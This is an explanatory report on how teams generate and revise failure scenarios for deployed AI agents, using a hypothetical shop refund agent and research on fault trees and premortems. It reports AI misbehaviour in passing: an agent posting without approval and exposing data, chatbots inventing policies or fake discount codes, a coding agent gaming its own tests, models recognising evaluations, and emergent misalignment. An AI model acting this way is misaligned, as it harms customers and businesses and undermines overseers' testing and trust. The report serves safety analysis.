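# Methods for generating and revising failure scenarios for deployed AI systems

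## What is a set of failure scenarios, and what is it for?

A failure scenario describes a path from a condition of use, through what an AI system does, to a harm. A scenario set is all the failure scenarios a team is considering for one system at one time. The team may keep it as a formal register or a folder of test cases, or it may exist only in people's heads. In each case, the people who deploy the system use it to decide what to test, guard against and monitor.

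The idea is older than modern AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote partly in answer to criticism of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety. They proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer becomes a row with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

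R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The scenario set is the first column. Nobody can estimate a probability or a damage for a row that is not there.

Safety engineers use some related terms that are easy to confuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

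### The parts of a scenario

"The chatbot might leak data" is too vague to act on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for more detail: the hazard that starts the sequence, the preconditions, the events in causal order, the points at which a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. For a deployed system, this reduces to four parts: the condition of use, the system's behaviour, the safeguard that was missing or failed, and the harm.

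An incident at Meta in early 2026 can be broken down in this way. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information and The Verge, an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, and the answer contained errors. Another employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta said that no user data was mishandled.

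The condition, the behaviour and the harm are fairly clear here, but which safeguard was missing is debatable. Meta's spokesperson pointed to the employee, who could have made other checks. One could equally point to the software, which let the agent post without approval. The choice matters because a team will usually fix whatever it has recorded as the missing safeguard.

### An example: the shop agent

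Suppose an online shop selling household goods runs a customer-service agent, a language model connected to the shop's software. Customers send it free-form messages in a chat window. The agent can read order records, issue refunds of up to €100 per order, send email from the shop's address and hand conversations to staff. Larger refunds need staff approval. The shop's policy lets customers who change their minds claim a refund within 30 days of delivery.

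The refund tool checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it already, and that the amount is within both the order total and the €100 limit. It does not check whether the policy allows the refund. An experimental refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well automated judges spot agents' mistakes, has a tool with the same gap.

In one scenario for this agent, a customer writes 47 days after delivery that she no longer wants an €80 kettle. The agent finds the order, does not compare the delivery date with the policy, and issues the refund. The tool accepts it because €80 is below the limit, and there is no other check. The shop loses €80 that it did not owe, and may lose more if other customers hear that late claims succeed.

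With four others, this makes a first list:

| Scenario | Condition of use | What the agent does | Missing safeguard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund | Customer asks after the 30 days | Issues the refund | Date check in the refund tool | Shop loses money |
| Wrong order | Customer has two orders and says "my order" | Acts on the one she did not mean | Confirmation of the order number | Wrong answer or wrong refund |
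| Empty promise | Customer demands €400 | Says that the refund is approved, or is with the finance team | Comparison of the reply with the agent's actual actions | Customer waits for money that is not coming |
| Invented policy | Customer asks something the policy does not cover | Makes up a rule | Comparison of the reply with the policy text | Customer relies on a false rule, and the shop may have to pay |
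| Leaked notes | The order record holds internal remarks | Copies them into an email | Filter on outgoing email | Private information gets out |

These scenarios are easy to imagine. *CARE* (2026) reports a live customer-service conversation in which the customer named one merchant and the agent looked up an order from another. The agent never checked the right order, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human. The empty promise appears almost word for word as a test task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026).

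Companies have already lost money and been embarrassed because their chatbots invented policies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes two cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger C$812.02 after its chatbot made up a bereavement discount. A support bot at the software company Cursor announced a one-device limit that did not exist. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated shop agent wrote a reminder to keep internal flags from a customer, then leaked internal details about her profile in its reply.

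### What a team does with the set

Each row gives the team work to do. For the late refund, one person writes a test in which a simulated customer asks for her money back on day 47, and another adds a date check to the refund tool. The team also sets up an alert for staff whenever a refund goes out on an order delivered more than 30 days earlier. They would have had no reason to do any of this if nobody had thought of late refunds.

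*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes public records about AI systems. Each record pairs a log of identified hazards with a description of the safeguards against each one, so the description leaves out any hazard that is not in the log.

The best evidence that gaps in understanding carry over into testing comes from *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents build a complete customer-service agent from a business's records and, on some tasks, by questioning a simulated client. The coding agents never saw the final test, so they had to write their own tests using the same understanding of the business that they had used to build the product. The strongest configuration passed 23.9% of the final simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for reference agents that an expert built with access to the answers.

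Shi and colleagues write that the self-made tests "encode their own blind spots". A builder who misses a rule is likely to leave it out of both the product and the tests. Every coding agent noticed when a booking timed out, but none noticed that search results continued on further pages, even when the marker for the next page appeared in a test transcript. One agent could not find a document that the records mentioned, so it invented the rule, wrote it into its own test scenario, and adjusted the product until the test passed. The gap between 23.9% and 82.2% also has other causes, such as shallow reading of the records, so it does not measure the effect of missing scenarios alone.

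The shop may still have some protection against a failure that its scenarios miss. The €100 limit caps the loss from any single bad refund, including kinds that nobody foresaw. In a case from Britain, if the report is true, a person checking an order prevented the loss. Championat, a Russian sports site, retold an online shop owner's account of a chatbot that answered questions and had no power to give discounts. After the chatbot had worked well for more than six months, a customer spent an hour drawing it into talk about percentages, and it produced a fake code, first for 25% off and then for 80%. The customer used it on an order of about £8,000, which the owner cancelled by hand. A team that reasoned from the chatbot's permissions would have had little reason to list fake discounts as a scenario. The story is second-hand and rests on the owner's word.

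### Surprises and coverage

Suppose the shop agent pays out a late refund next month. The team may have listed this scenario and judged it correctly, so the alarm goes off and staff know what to do. The team may have listed it but thought it too unlikely to deserve a date check. Or the team may never have listed it. In this report, a surprise is a failure, found in testing or in use, that matches no scenario in the set at that time, so only the third case counts as one.

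Risk researchers often use "black swan" more broadly. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) applies the term to extreme events that nobody knew of, those that the analyst did not know of but others did, and those that people had judged to have a negligible probability. Offshore Norge's report for the Norwegian offshore industry also includes events that people had considered unrealistic.

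The narrower definition is useful because the remedies differ. A team that misjudged a listed scenario needs better evidence about its probability to correct that row, while a team that never listed the scenario needs a way to produce new rows. Where other people already know of the danger, asking them may be enough. The shop's returns desk, for example, probably knows things about customers that its software team does not. On tasks where only the simulated client knew some of the requirements, Shi and colleagues found that builds scored 0.16 on average when the coding agent asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more. This is a correlation, and better coding agents may simply ask more questions.

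Coverage is the share of the failures a system can really produce that the scenario set includes:

coverage = (real failures in the set) ÷ (all failures the system can produce)

If the shop agent could fail in 40 distinct ways and the list held ten of them, coverage would be 25%. Adding ten scenarios that could never happen would double the length of the list without changing coverage. However, nobody knows the total number of ways the agent could fail. Kaplan and Garrick accepted a critic's objection that the real list of scenarios is infinite and every analysis is therefore incomplete. They added a row called "other" for everything that nobody had thought of. This row makes the table logically complete and allows an estimate of what is missing, but nobody can write a test for it.

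How broadly people write their scenarios also affects the count of surprises. "The agent gives a wrong answer" would match almost any failure, so almost none would be recorded as a surprise. A scenario should be specific enough to act on. In one from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the order lookup reports a total of five orders but returns only three, and the agent has to mention the discrepancy without making up the other two. The same benchmark leaves out requests with no reliable right answer, such as one for the refund status of all returned orders when no tool can filter for them. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs gradable tasks, but a scenario set should include such requests because customers will make them.

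### Why AI systems are hard to list for

An engineer can work through the combinations of the few fields in a website's returns form, but customers can type anything into a chat window. In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer returning two orders wanted each refund to go to the payment method used for the other order, and would accept the original methods if that was not allowed. The agent agreed to try the swap before establishing whether the policy permitted it. An engineer would not think of that request by reading a list of the agent's tools.

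An engineer can read the code of the shop's refund tool and see that it lacks a date check, but cannot inspect the model in the same way. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers "grow" current AI models from data and computing power without a complete blueprint of their internal logic, which makes the models' behaviour harder to predict than that of systems designed part by part. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that general-purpose AI strains older methods of hazard identification, which engineers developed for bounded systems with predictable behaviour.

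The list also goes out of date. If the shop gives its agent a memory of past conversations, new failures become possible. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to parcels that customers signed for. A new version of the underlying model can change the agent's behaviour even when the shop changes nothing else. Users also change, and some learn from experience. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers who use what they learned from their first 100 failed attempts in the 101st.

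### Generating, testing and revising

For these reasons, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes hazard identification as "an iterative and through-life process". A team generates scenarios, tests the system, revises the set based on what it finds, and starts again.

Teams can generate new scenarios through counterfactual failure reasoning, in which they assume that a failure has happened, or that a past event went worse than it did, and work out how. They can also use hazard analysis, in which they examine a system's parts or control actions one by one, or borrow from published taxonomies and incident databases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness, and that many databases depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent the most publicised incidents.

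Testing shows which listed failures the system produces and can reveal others. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), so a team should choose some disconfirming tests, which would probably give a different result if its current belief were false. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or AI systems to make the system fail. An auditor agent is an AI system that designs and runs tests on another model to find unwanted behaviour. In a deployment simulation, developers replay recorded conversations using an unreleased model to see how it would have answered. Researchers can score any of these methods using planted failures, which are faults they put into a system on purpose.

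All such testing assumes that a model's behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour in ordinary use, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out. This assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

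Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell a test from real use when asked, but not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. The evidence on those points is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A pass on the shop's day-47 test is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the customer is called Test User and every order costs exactly €50.

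The shop revises its scenarios after a surprise, an incident or a near miss, and after any change to the model, the tools or the refund policy, whether or not the law requires it to identify risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend recording in the risk register its scope and assumptions, the methods used to produce it, and each dated version. The assumptions are easy to leave out and often the most useful part. If the shop has written down that customers reach the agent only through the chat window, its staff can see which scenarios to review when it lets the agent read incoming email.

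## Why do failures get left off the list?

People tend to judge a list by what is on it and overlook what is missing. In the 1970s, three psychologists measured this tendency using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how the layout of a fault tree affects people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one failure, divides its causes into main branches and lists specific causes under each branch. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complex system could fail and how likely that is. The tree in this experiment had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The specific causes included corroded battery terminals and a transmission that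 was not in park or neutral.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later described the procedure and results. College students read that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". They then estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start were due to each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six main branches removed.

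| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
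| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing a branch from a drawing does not change how cars break down, so its share should have moved to "all other problems". In the group that did not see the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the correct figure for "all other problems" was 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%, but the students gave 14.0%. Only about 16% of the missing share went to "all other problems" in that group, and about 28% in the other. The rest went to the branches still shown.

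A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures were less likely overall. If the same is true of scenario sets, a manager who reads the shop's five scenarios may underestimate both what is missing and how often the agent fails. A note saying that the list is incomplete is unlikely to be enough, because the students had read one.

### Do experts do better?

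Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The full-tree group attributed 6.0% of failures to "all other problems". Based on that group's answers, the second group should have attributed 44.1% to it, but attributed only 21.5%.

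The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the right place, compared with 16% for students with the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which slightly understates how much better the mechanics did. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of the difference. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

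An experienced reviewer is therefore worth having, but asking her whether the finished list looks complete is a poor use of her experience.

### Why the missing share stays missing

Psychologists disagreed about the cause of this effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared three explanations:

- **Availability:** people do not think of the causes that the tree leaves out.
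- **Ambiguity:** people think of a missing cause but put it under a branch that is still there. Someone who thinks of defective wiring, for example, might count it as a battery problem when there is no ignition branch.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, so they keep "all other problems" small.

If the third explanation is right, the students' answers were fairly reasonable, because it is sensible to trust a diagram that seems to come from someone who knows about cars.

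Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was. They also had people generate causes, which isolated the effect of availability, and sort causes into categories, which showed how much ambiguity there was. Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers could not remove made it worse. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimate.

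Ambiguous entries could easily keep a failure off the shop's list. Suppose the agent emails one customer's address to another. A reviewer might assume that "wrong order" or "leaked notes" already covers this, but neither test would catch it, because the first checks which order the agent acts on and the second looks for internal remarks.

### Writing a list from nothing

The students and mechanics were judging a list that someone else had written. A team that deploys an AI system usually has to write its own. Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, spent six years studying this kind of task for the US Navy. In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), he criticised decision theory for usually starting with the possible actions and outcomes already laid out. A decision can be the best one according to a person's model of the situation and still be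 bad if the model leaves something out.

Gettys treated generating possible actions, states of the world that could affect them, and possible outcomes as separate tasks. Writing a failure scenario mostly involves states of the world and outcomes, but the findings on actions are also discouraging. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* reports that college students given realistic problems rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. Several studies repeated this result. In one, Pliske, Gettys and colleagues offered students substantial amounts of money, but the students came up with neither more ideas nor better ones.

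In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance*, Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) also found that people produced few of the good options and overestimated how complete their lists were. The participants proposed solutions rather than failures, so a team cannot use their scores to estimate how many scenarios it has missed. But the experiment with monetary incentives suggests that telling people to try harder will not help much.

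People can also leave a scenario off the list after thinking of it. In Gettys's model of hypothesis generation, people retrieve an idea from memory, check that it is logically consistent, and judge whether it is plausible. A team might well have thought of the fake discounts in the British shop owner's story and dismissed them as impossible. Recording each rejected scenario, with the reason, would let someone return to it later.

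### What comes to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine or recall examples of it. This often works because common events are usually easier to recall, but it works badly when people's examples come from an unrepresentative source.

Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers' coverage with death statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but the papers printed about three times as many articles about homicides. People's estimates of how many died from each cause closely followed the coverage, even after the researchers took the true death rates into account. Slovic and colleagues add that people's views could also influence the coverage, since newspapers write about what their readers think is important.

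Personal experience can mislead people too. The geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated the losses from recent floods as the most they needed to worry about. Similarly, a shop whose largest bad refund so far was €80 may never consider the possibility of several hundred small ones in a week.

Confidence is not a reliable guide to what a person has overlooked. In another experiment, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to people not realising how shaky the assumptions behind their knowledge are.

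They also list ways experts have overlooked or misjudged paths to disaster. For each one, the table adds a possible equivalent for the shop agent.

| What experts missed | Historical example | Possible equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human error in running the system | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Staff approve a large refund without opening the order |
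| Limits of current knowledge | Farmers and others used the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | The team assumes that an agent that follows the policy in English also follows it in Polish |
| How the parts work together | Loss of pressure in the DC-10 aircraft's cargo hold could destroy vital controls | A refund for a late parcel makes the warehouse software cancel the replacement |
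| Slow, cumulative harm | Scientists were slow to discover the effects of acid rain | Small goodwill refunds add up over months without setting off an alert |
| People's response to a safeguard | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains | Staff stop checking refunds because there is a €100 limit |
| One cause that defeats several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | The refund tool and the staff alert both use the same wrong delivery date |

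None of the shop's first five scenarios covers these failures. The last one defeats both protections the team added against late refunds.

### When specialists do not expect the failure either

Most drivers know that ignition systems fail and only need a reminder. With AI systems, even specialists may not have the relevant knowledge.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, or trained them further, on examples of insecure code. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code. Such a model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a test made up only of direct requests could miss the change.

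Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Because the failure was on the list, poor recall cannot explain why they did not expect it. They seem to have had a mistaken view of how fine-tuning affects a model. But one result does not show how often specialists are wrong about models in general.

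Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and training a very small set of added weights was enough to cause it. Teams can now learn about this failure from published research. If the shop fine-tunes its agent on old conversations between staff and customers, it should add a scenario in which the training changes behaviour unrelated to refunds, and test it with open-ended questions. The researchers used insecure code and bad advice rather than ordinary shop conversations, so their results justify testing the agent but don't show that it will fail.

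People who use AI systems can also misjudge where those systems will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who had seen a model answer one question judged its ability to answer others. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because earlier successes had made people trust them too much.

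That study used models that are long out of date, so it cannot show how often people misjudge current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a longer run of successes may make people more willing to trust them with untested tasks. If the shop's owner watches the agent handle a complicated return perfectly, he may decide that simple returns don't need a test.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

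A failure may be missing from the list because nobody on the team knows about it, because someone knows about it but does not think of it at the time, or because someone thinks of it and keeps quiet. Any of these could explain why the late refund was left off, and each needs a different remedy.

A failure may be left off the list because the team doesn't know it can happen. For example, the software team may not know that customers ask for refunds after the deadline, or that the model will agree to them. The team needs new information, which it can get by asking the returns desk, reading about failures elsewhere, testing the agent or studying real conversations. Holding another meeting of the same people, or running tests that can only confirm what they already believe, is unlikely to help.

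**Failure to recall.** The engineer who built the refund tool may know that it does not check dates but forget this when writing the list. The fault-tree experiment shows how much a prompt can matter. Students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed 39% of all failures to them in total, while students who did not see them attributed only 14% to "all other problems". The engineer needs a prompt such as "Which rules in the refund policy does the tool not enforce?" It is also sensible to have people write their own lists before they see the team's, since the existing rows are likely to draw their attention.

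**Incentives to keep quiet.** The engineer may think of the missing date check but not mention it, because the launch is on Friday and she would have to do the extra work. Slovic and colleagues give an example from early research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Some of these scientists publicly raised the remote risk that newly created organisms could cause contamination. According to a 1978 account quoted in the chapter, people first praised them for their sense of responsibility, then vilified them as the debate became heated. Leaders in the field soon regretted raising the subject.

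That single episode does not show how often people stay silent, but it does show that raising a hypothetical failure can harm the person who raises it. The shop could reduce that harm by letting staff add scenarios anonymously, assigning the repair to someone other than the person who raised the problem, and having someone with no stake in the launch date decide which scenarios to reject. The experiment in which students earned money for better ideas does not count against this, because it tested whether rewards help people think of more ideas, not whether people speak up when doing so no longer harms them.

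When a failure occurs that wasn't on the list, the team can try to find out which cause kept it off. Messages and drafts from before the failure are better evidence than what people remember afterwards. If an engineer wrote "no date check, fix after launch?" in a chat three weeks before the first late refund, the shop needs to find out why her question never reached the list, rather than lengthen its checklist.

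## Does imagining that the system has already failed help?

An engineer who knows that the refund tool has no date check may forget to mention it, or keep quiet because the launch is on Friday. Klein (2007) argued in *Performing a Project Premortem* that many projects fail because people who know about the weaknesses are reluctant to raise them during planning. He described an exercise for such people called a premortem, a form of counterfactual failure reasoning in which the team assumes that the project has already failed and works out why.

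### Running a premortem

Klein's version has five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until someone has recorded them all.
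5. The project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein contrasts a premortem with an ordinary critique, in which the leader asks what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader starts by saying that the plan has failed, so nobody has to argue that it is bad.

Suppose the shop holds a premortem a week before launching its agent. The owner says that it is December, the agent has done so much damage that he has just switched it off for good, and he wants to know what happened. Five people read out these causes:

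| Who wrote it | Cause | Scenario for the set |
|---|---|---|
| Returns desk | "We paid for empty boxes" | The courier scans a return, the order record changes to "returned", and the agent issues the refund before anyone opens the parcel |
| Accountant | "We paid people twice" | A customer gets her money back through her bank and then asks the agent for a refund, and the refund tool can't see bank disputes |
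| Customer-service manager | "Somebody got burned" | A customer writes that her kettle gave off sparks, the agent refunds her and ends the chat, and nobody warns the other buyers |
| Engineer | "Nobody read the handovers" | The agent passes an urgent conversation to staff on Friday evening, and they see it on Monday |
| Marketing | "Our emails went to spam" | The agent sends so many follow-up emails that mail providers block the shop's address, and order confirmations stop arriving |

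None of these was among the shop's earlier scenarios. The kettle case is the most serious, and a test of the refund policy would not catch it because the refund is correct. The team could fix it by having the agent forward to staff every message that mentions sparks, smoke or injury, regardless of the refund decision.

Some causes will need to be merged or moved elsewhere. "It gave refunds too easily" is probably a vaguer description of the late refund. "The model's supplier tripled its prices" could end the project, but it doesn't involve the agent's behavior, so it belongs in the shop's business plan.

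Klein describes two real premortems. In the first, a team was preparing to give advanced algorithms to military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention. In the second, a senior executive wrote that a research project had failed because there was no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

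In both cases, someone in the room already knew about the problem. A premortem can help people recall what they know and make it easier for them to speak up, but the shop's team cannot use one to learn how a model behaves in Polish if none of them has tried it.

### Thirty per cent more of what?

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight, or imagining that a future event has already happened, improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for outcomes by 30%. Other writers on premortems often repeat the figure.

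*The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, reports that people in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support Klein's use of the word "correctly".

Despite the term "prospective hindsight", the benefit may come from certainty rather than from looking back, because a past event is normally also a certain one. The chapter describes the effect in terms of certainty, and Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, who ran a later trial, also credit certainty for part of the premortem's effect. If they are right, the owner could probably leave out the story about December and simply say that the agent is going to fail. He should avoid saying that it "might"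 fail, because that lets people spend the meeting discussing whether it will.

A 30% longer list is not necessarily better. In the earlier example, the set held ten of the agent's 40 possible failures. If an ordinary meeting produces 20 suggestions and four are both real and new, coverage rises from 25% to 35% (14 of 40). If a premortem produces 26 suggestions instead, coverage is still 35% when the six extra ones are duplicates or could never happen, but 50% (20 of 40) when all six are real and new. To find out, the team would have to compare each suggestion with the scenarios it already had, then test whether the agent can produce the failure.

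### Confidence is the wrong measure

Much of the later research measured how confident people felt about a plan. *The premortem* describes a study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students, divided among five conditions, assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Klein had invented the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed. Doing this reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students came up with solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

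Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a more everyday plan. They asked 53 students to imagine that their university had emailed them about a possible security breach and given them five days to change their password or lose network access. One group imagined that the plan had failed completely (a premortem), another that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group made no significant difference to confidence, though with so few people a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

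Keysor and colleagues concluded that a small change in procedure led to better idea generation. Their reported results do not support this, because the results covered only confidence and how well the students felt they understood the plan. The researchers left the reasons and solutions to future studies.

Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the person was too confident. Losing confidence in a sound plan makes their judgment less accurate. A team can also lose confidence because of causes of failure that aren't real, then regain it by fixing those causes while the real ones remain.

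The number of causes people try to list can also affect their confidence. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after they learned their grades. The effect depended on both what the students thought about and how easily the thoughts came. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely. If the shop's owner asks everyone for a dozen causes, he may get a longer list but make the team overconfident.

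### Do premortems find better reasons?

The best comparison so far is a 2016 trial by Darrin Gallop and colleagues with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind it, starts from the point that a team implicitly accepts any risk it has not identified. *The premortem* describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse.

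Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had found the serious risks that the project had missed, and the premortem teams again did better. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because teams can't easily match a real failure just by writing more or sounding plausible. But this is only one case, and 101 people in teams of four to six make only 17 to 25 teams. An engineer in 2016 may also have known things about fuses that the original planners did not.

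A premortem might beat brainstorming only because it tells people to think about disaster, so a fairer comparison is with asking people to imagine the worst case. In one experiment, 72 people from university organisations used one of these two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ statistically significantly in how many reasons or solutions people produced. In another experiment, 82 people considered a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons than those who imagined the worst case.

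In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, and that difference may be more useful to a team than the totals. When the shop's staff can't think of any more causes for the agent's failure, the owner could ask them to describe the worst single conversation the agent could have, and they would probably come up with a few more causes.

A study of 52 US Army cadets tested performance, which is a more direct measure than opinions about a plan. The cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises that required planning. They used a premortem in half of the cases and the standard military method of evaluating a plan in the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less fixated, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the exercises. However, a foul breaks a rule that the organisers have already written down, so this result shows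 that teams handled foreseeable trouble better but doesn't show that they imagined anything new.

### From the list to the plan

People can find good reasons why something might fail and then do nothing about them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them blame their failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Participants who imagined failure were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

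These people were individually explaining their own future failures, and a project team may behave differently. The risk is still visible at the shop, where "Customers lied to it" and "the new version of the model was worse" put the blame outside the team. Both could be the start of a useful scenario, because customers do lie and models do change. For each cause, the team should ask what safeguard it could have had. If nobody can name one, the person who wrote the cause may be making excuses in advance.

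Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, found a similar gap in real projects. Ten teams, with 68 members, held premortems early in a year of work on a computer game. The teams identified an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Too much complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. All ten teams did a premortem, so the study cannot show whether another method would have found fewer reasons.

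Project teams at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina where failures are expensive, have also used premortems for years. EFCOG, an association of contractors that work for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 of these premortems from a period of almost eight years and concluded that they had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. That is a good reason to try one, but the reviewers were judging a practice that the site had already adopted.

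A team could also have a language model do the premortem. Product on Purpose, a software project that includes a premortem for AI assistants to run, warns in its documentation that the evidence comes from people and may not carry over to AI. One good reason for the warning is that a premortem helps people partly by making it safe to disagree with their manager, and a model may not need that help. A model can also write 200 causes as easily as 20, so the length of its list means even less. The list may include failures at other companies that nobody at the shop has heard of, but it won't account for the staff queue being empty from Friday evening to Monday unless somebody gives the model that information. As with any existing list, the staff should write their own before they read the model's.

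### Making a real event worse

Analysts can also start from a real event, rather than the invented failure used in a premortem, and ask what small change would have made it worse. This method is called a downward counterfactual. After an accident, people usually ask instead what would have prevented it. Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, has promoted downward counterfactuals as a way to find disasters that nearly happened.

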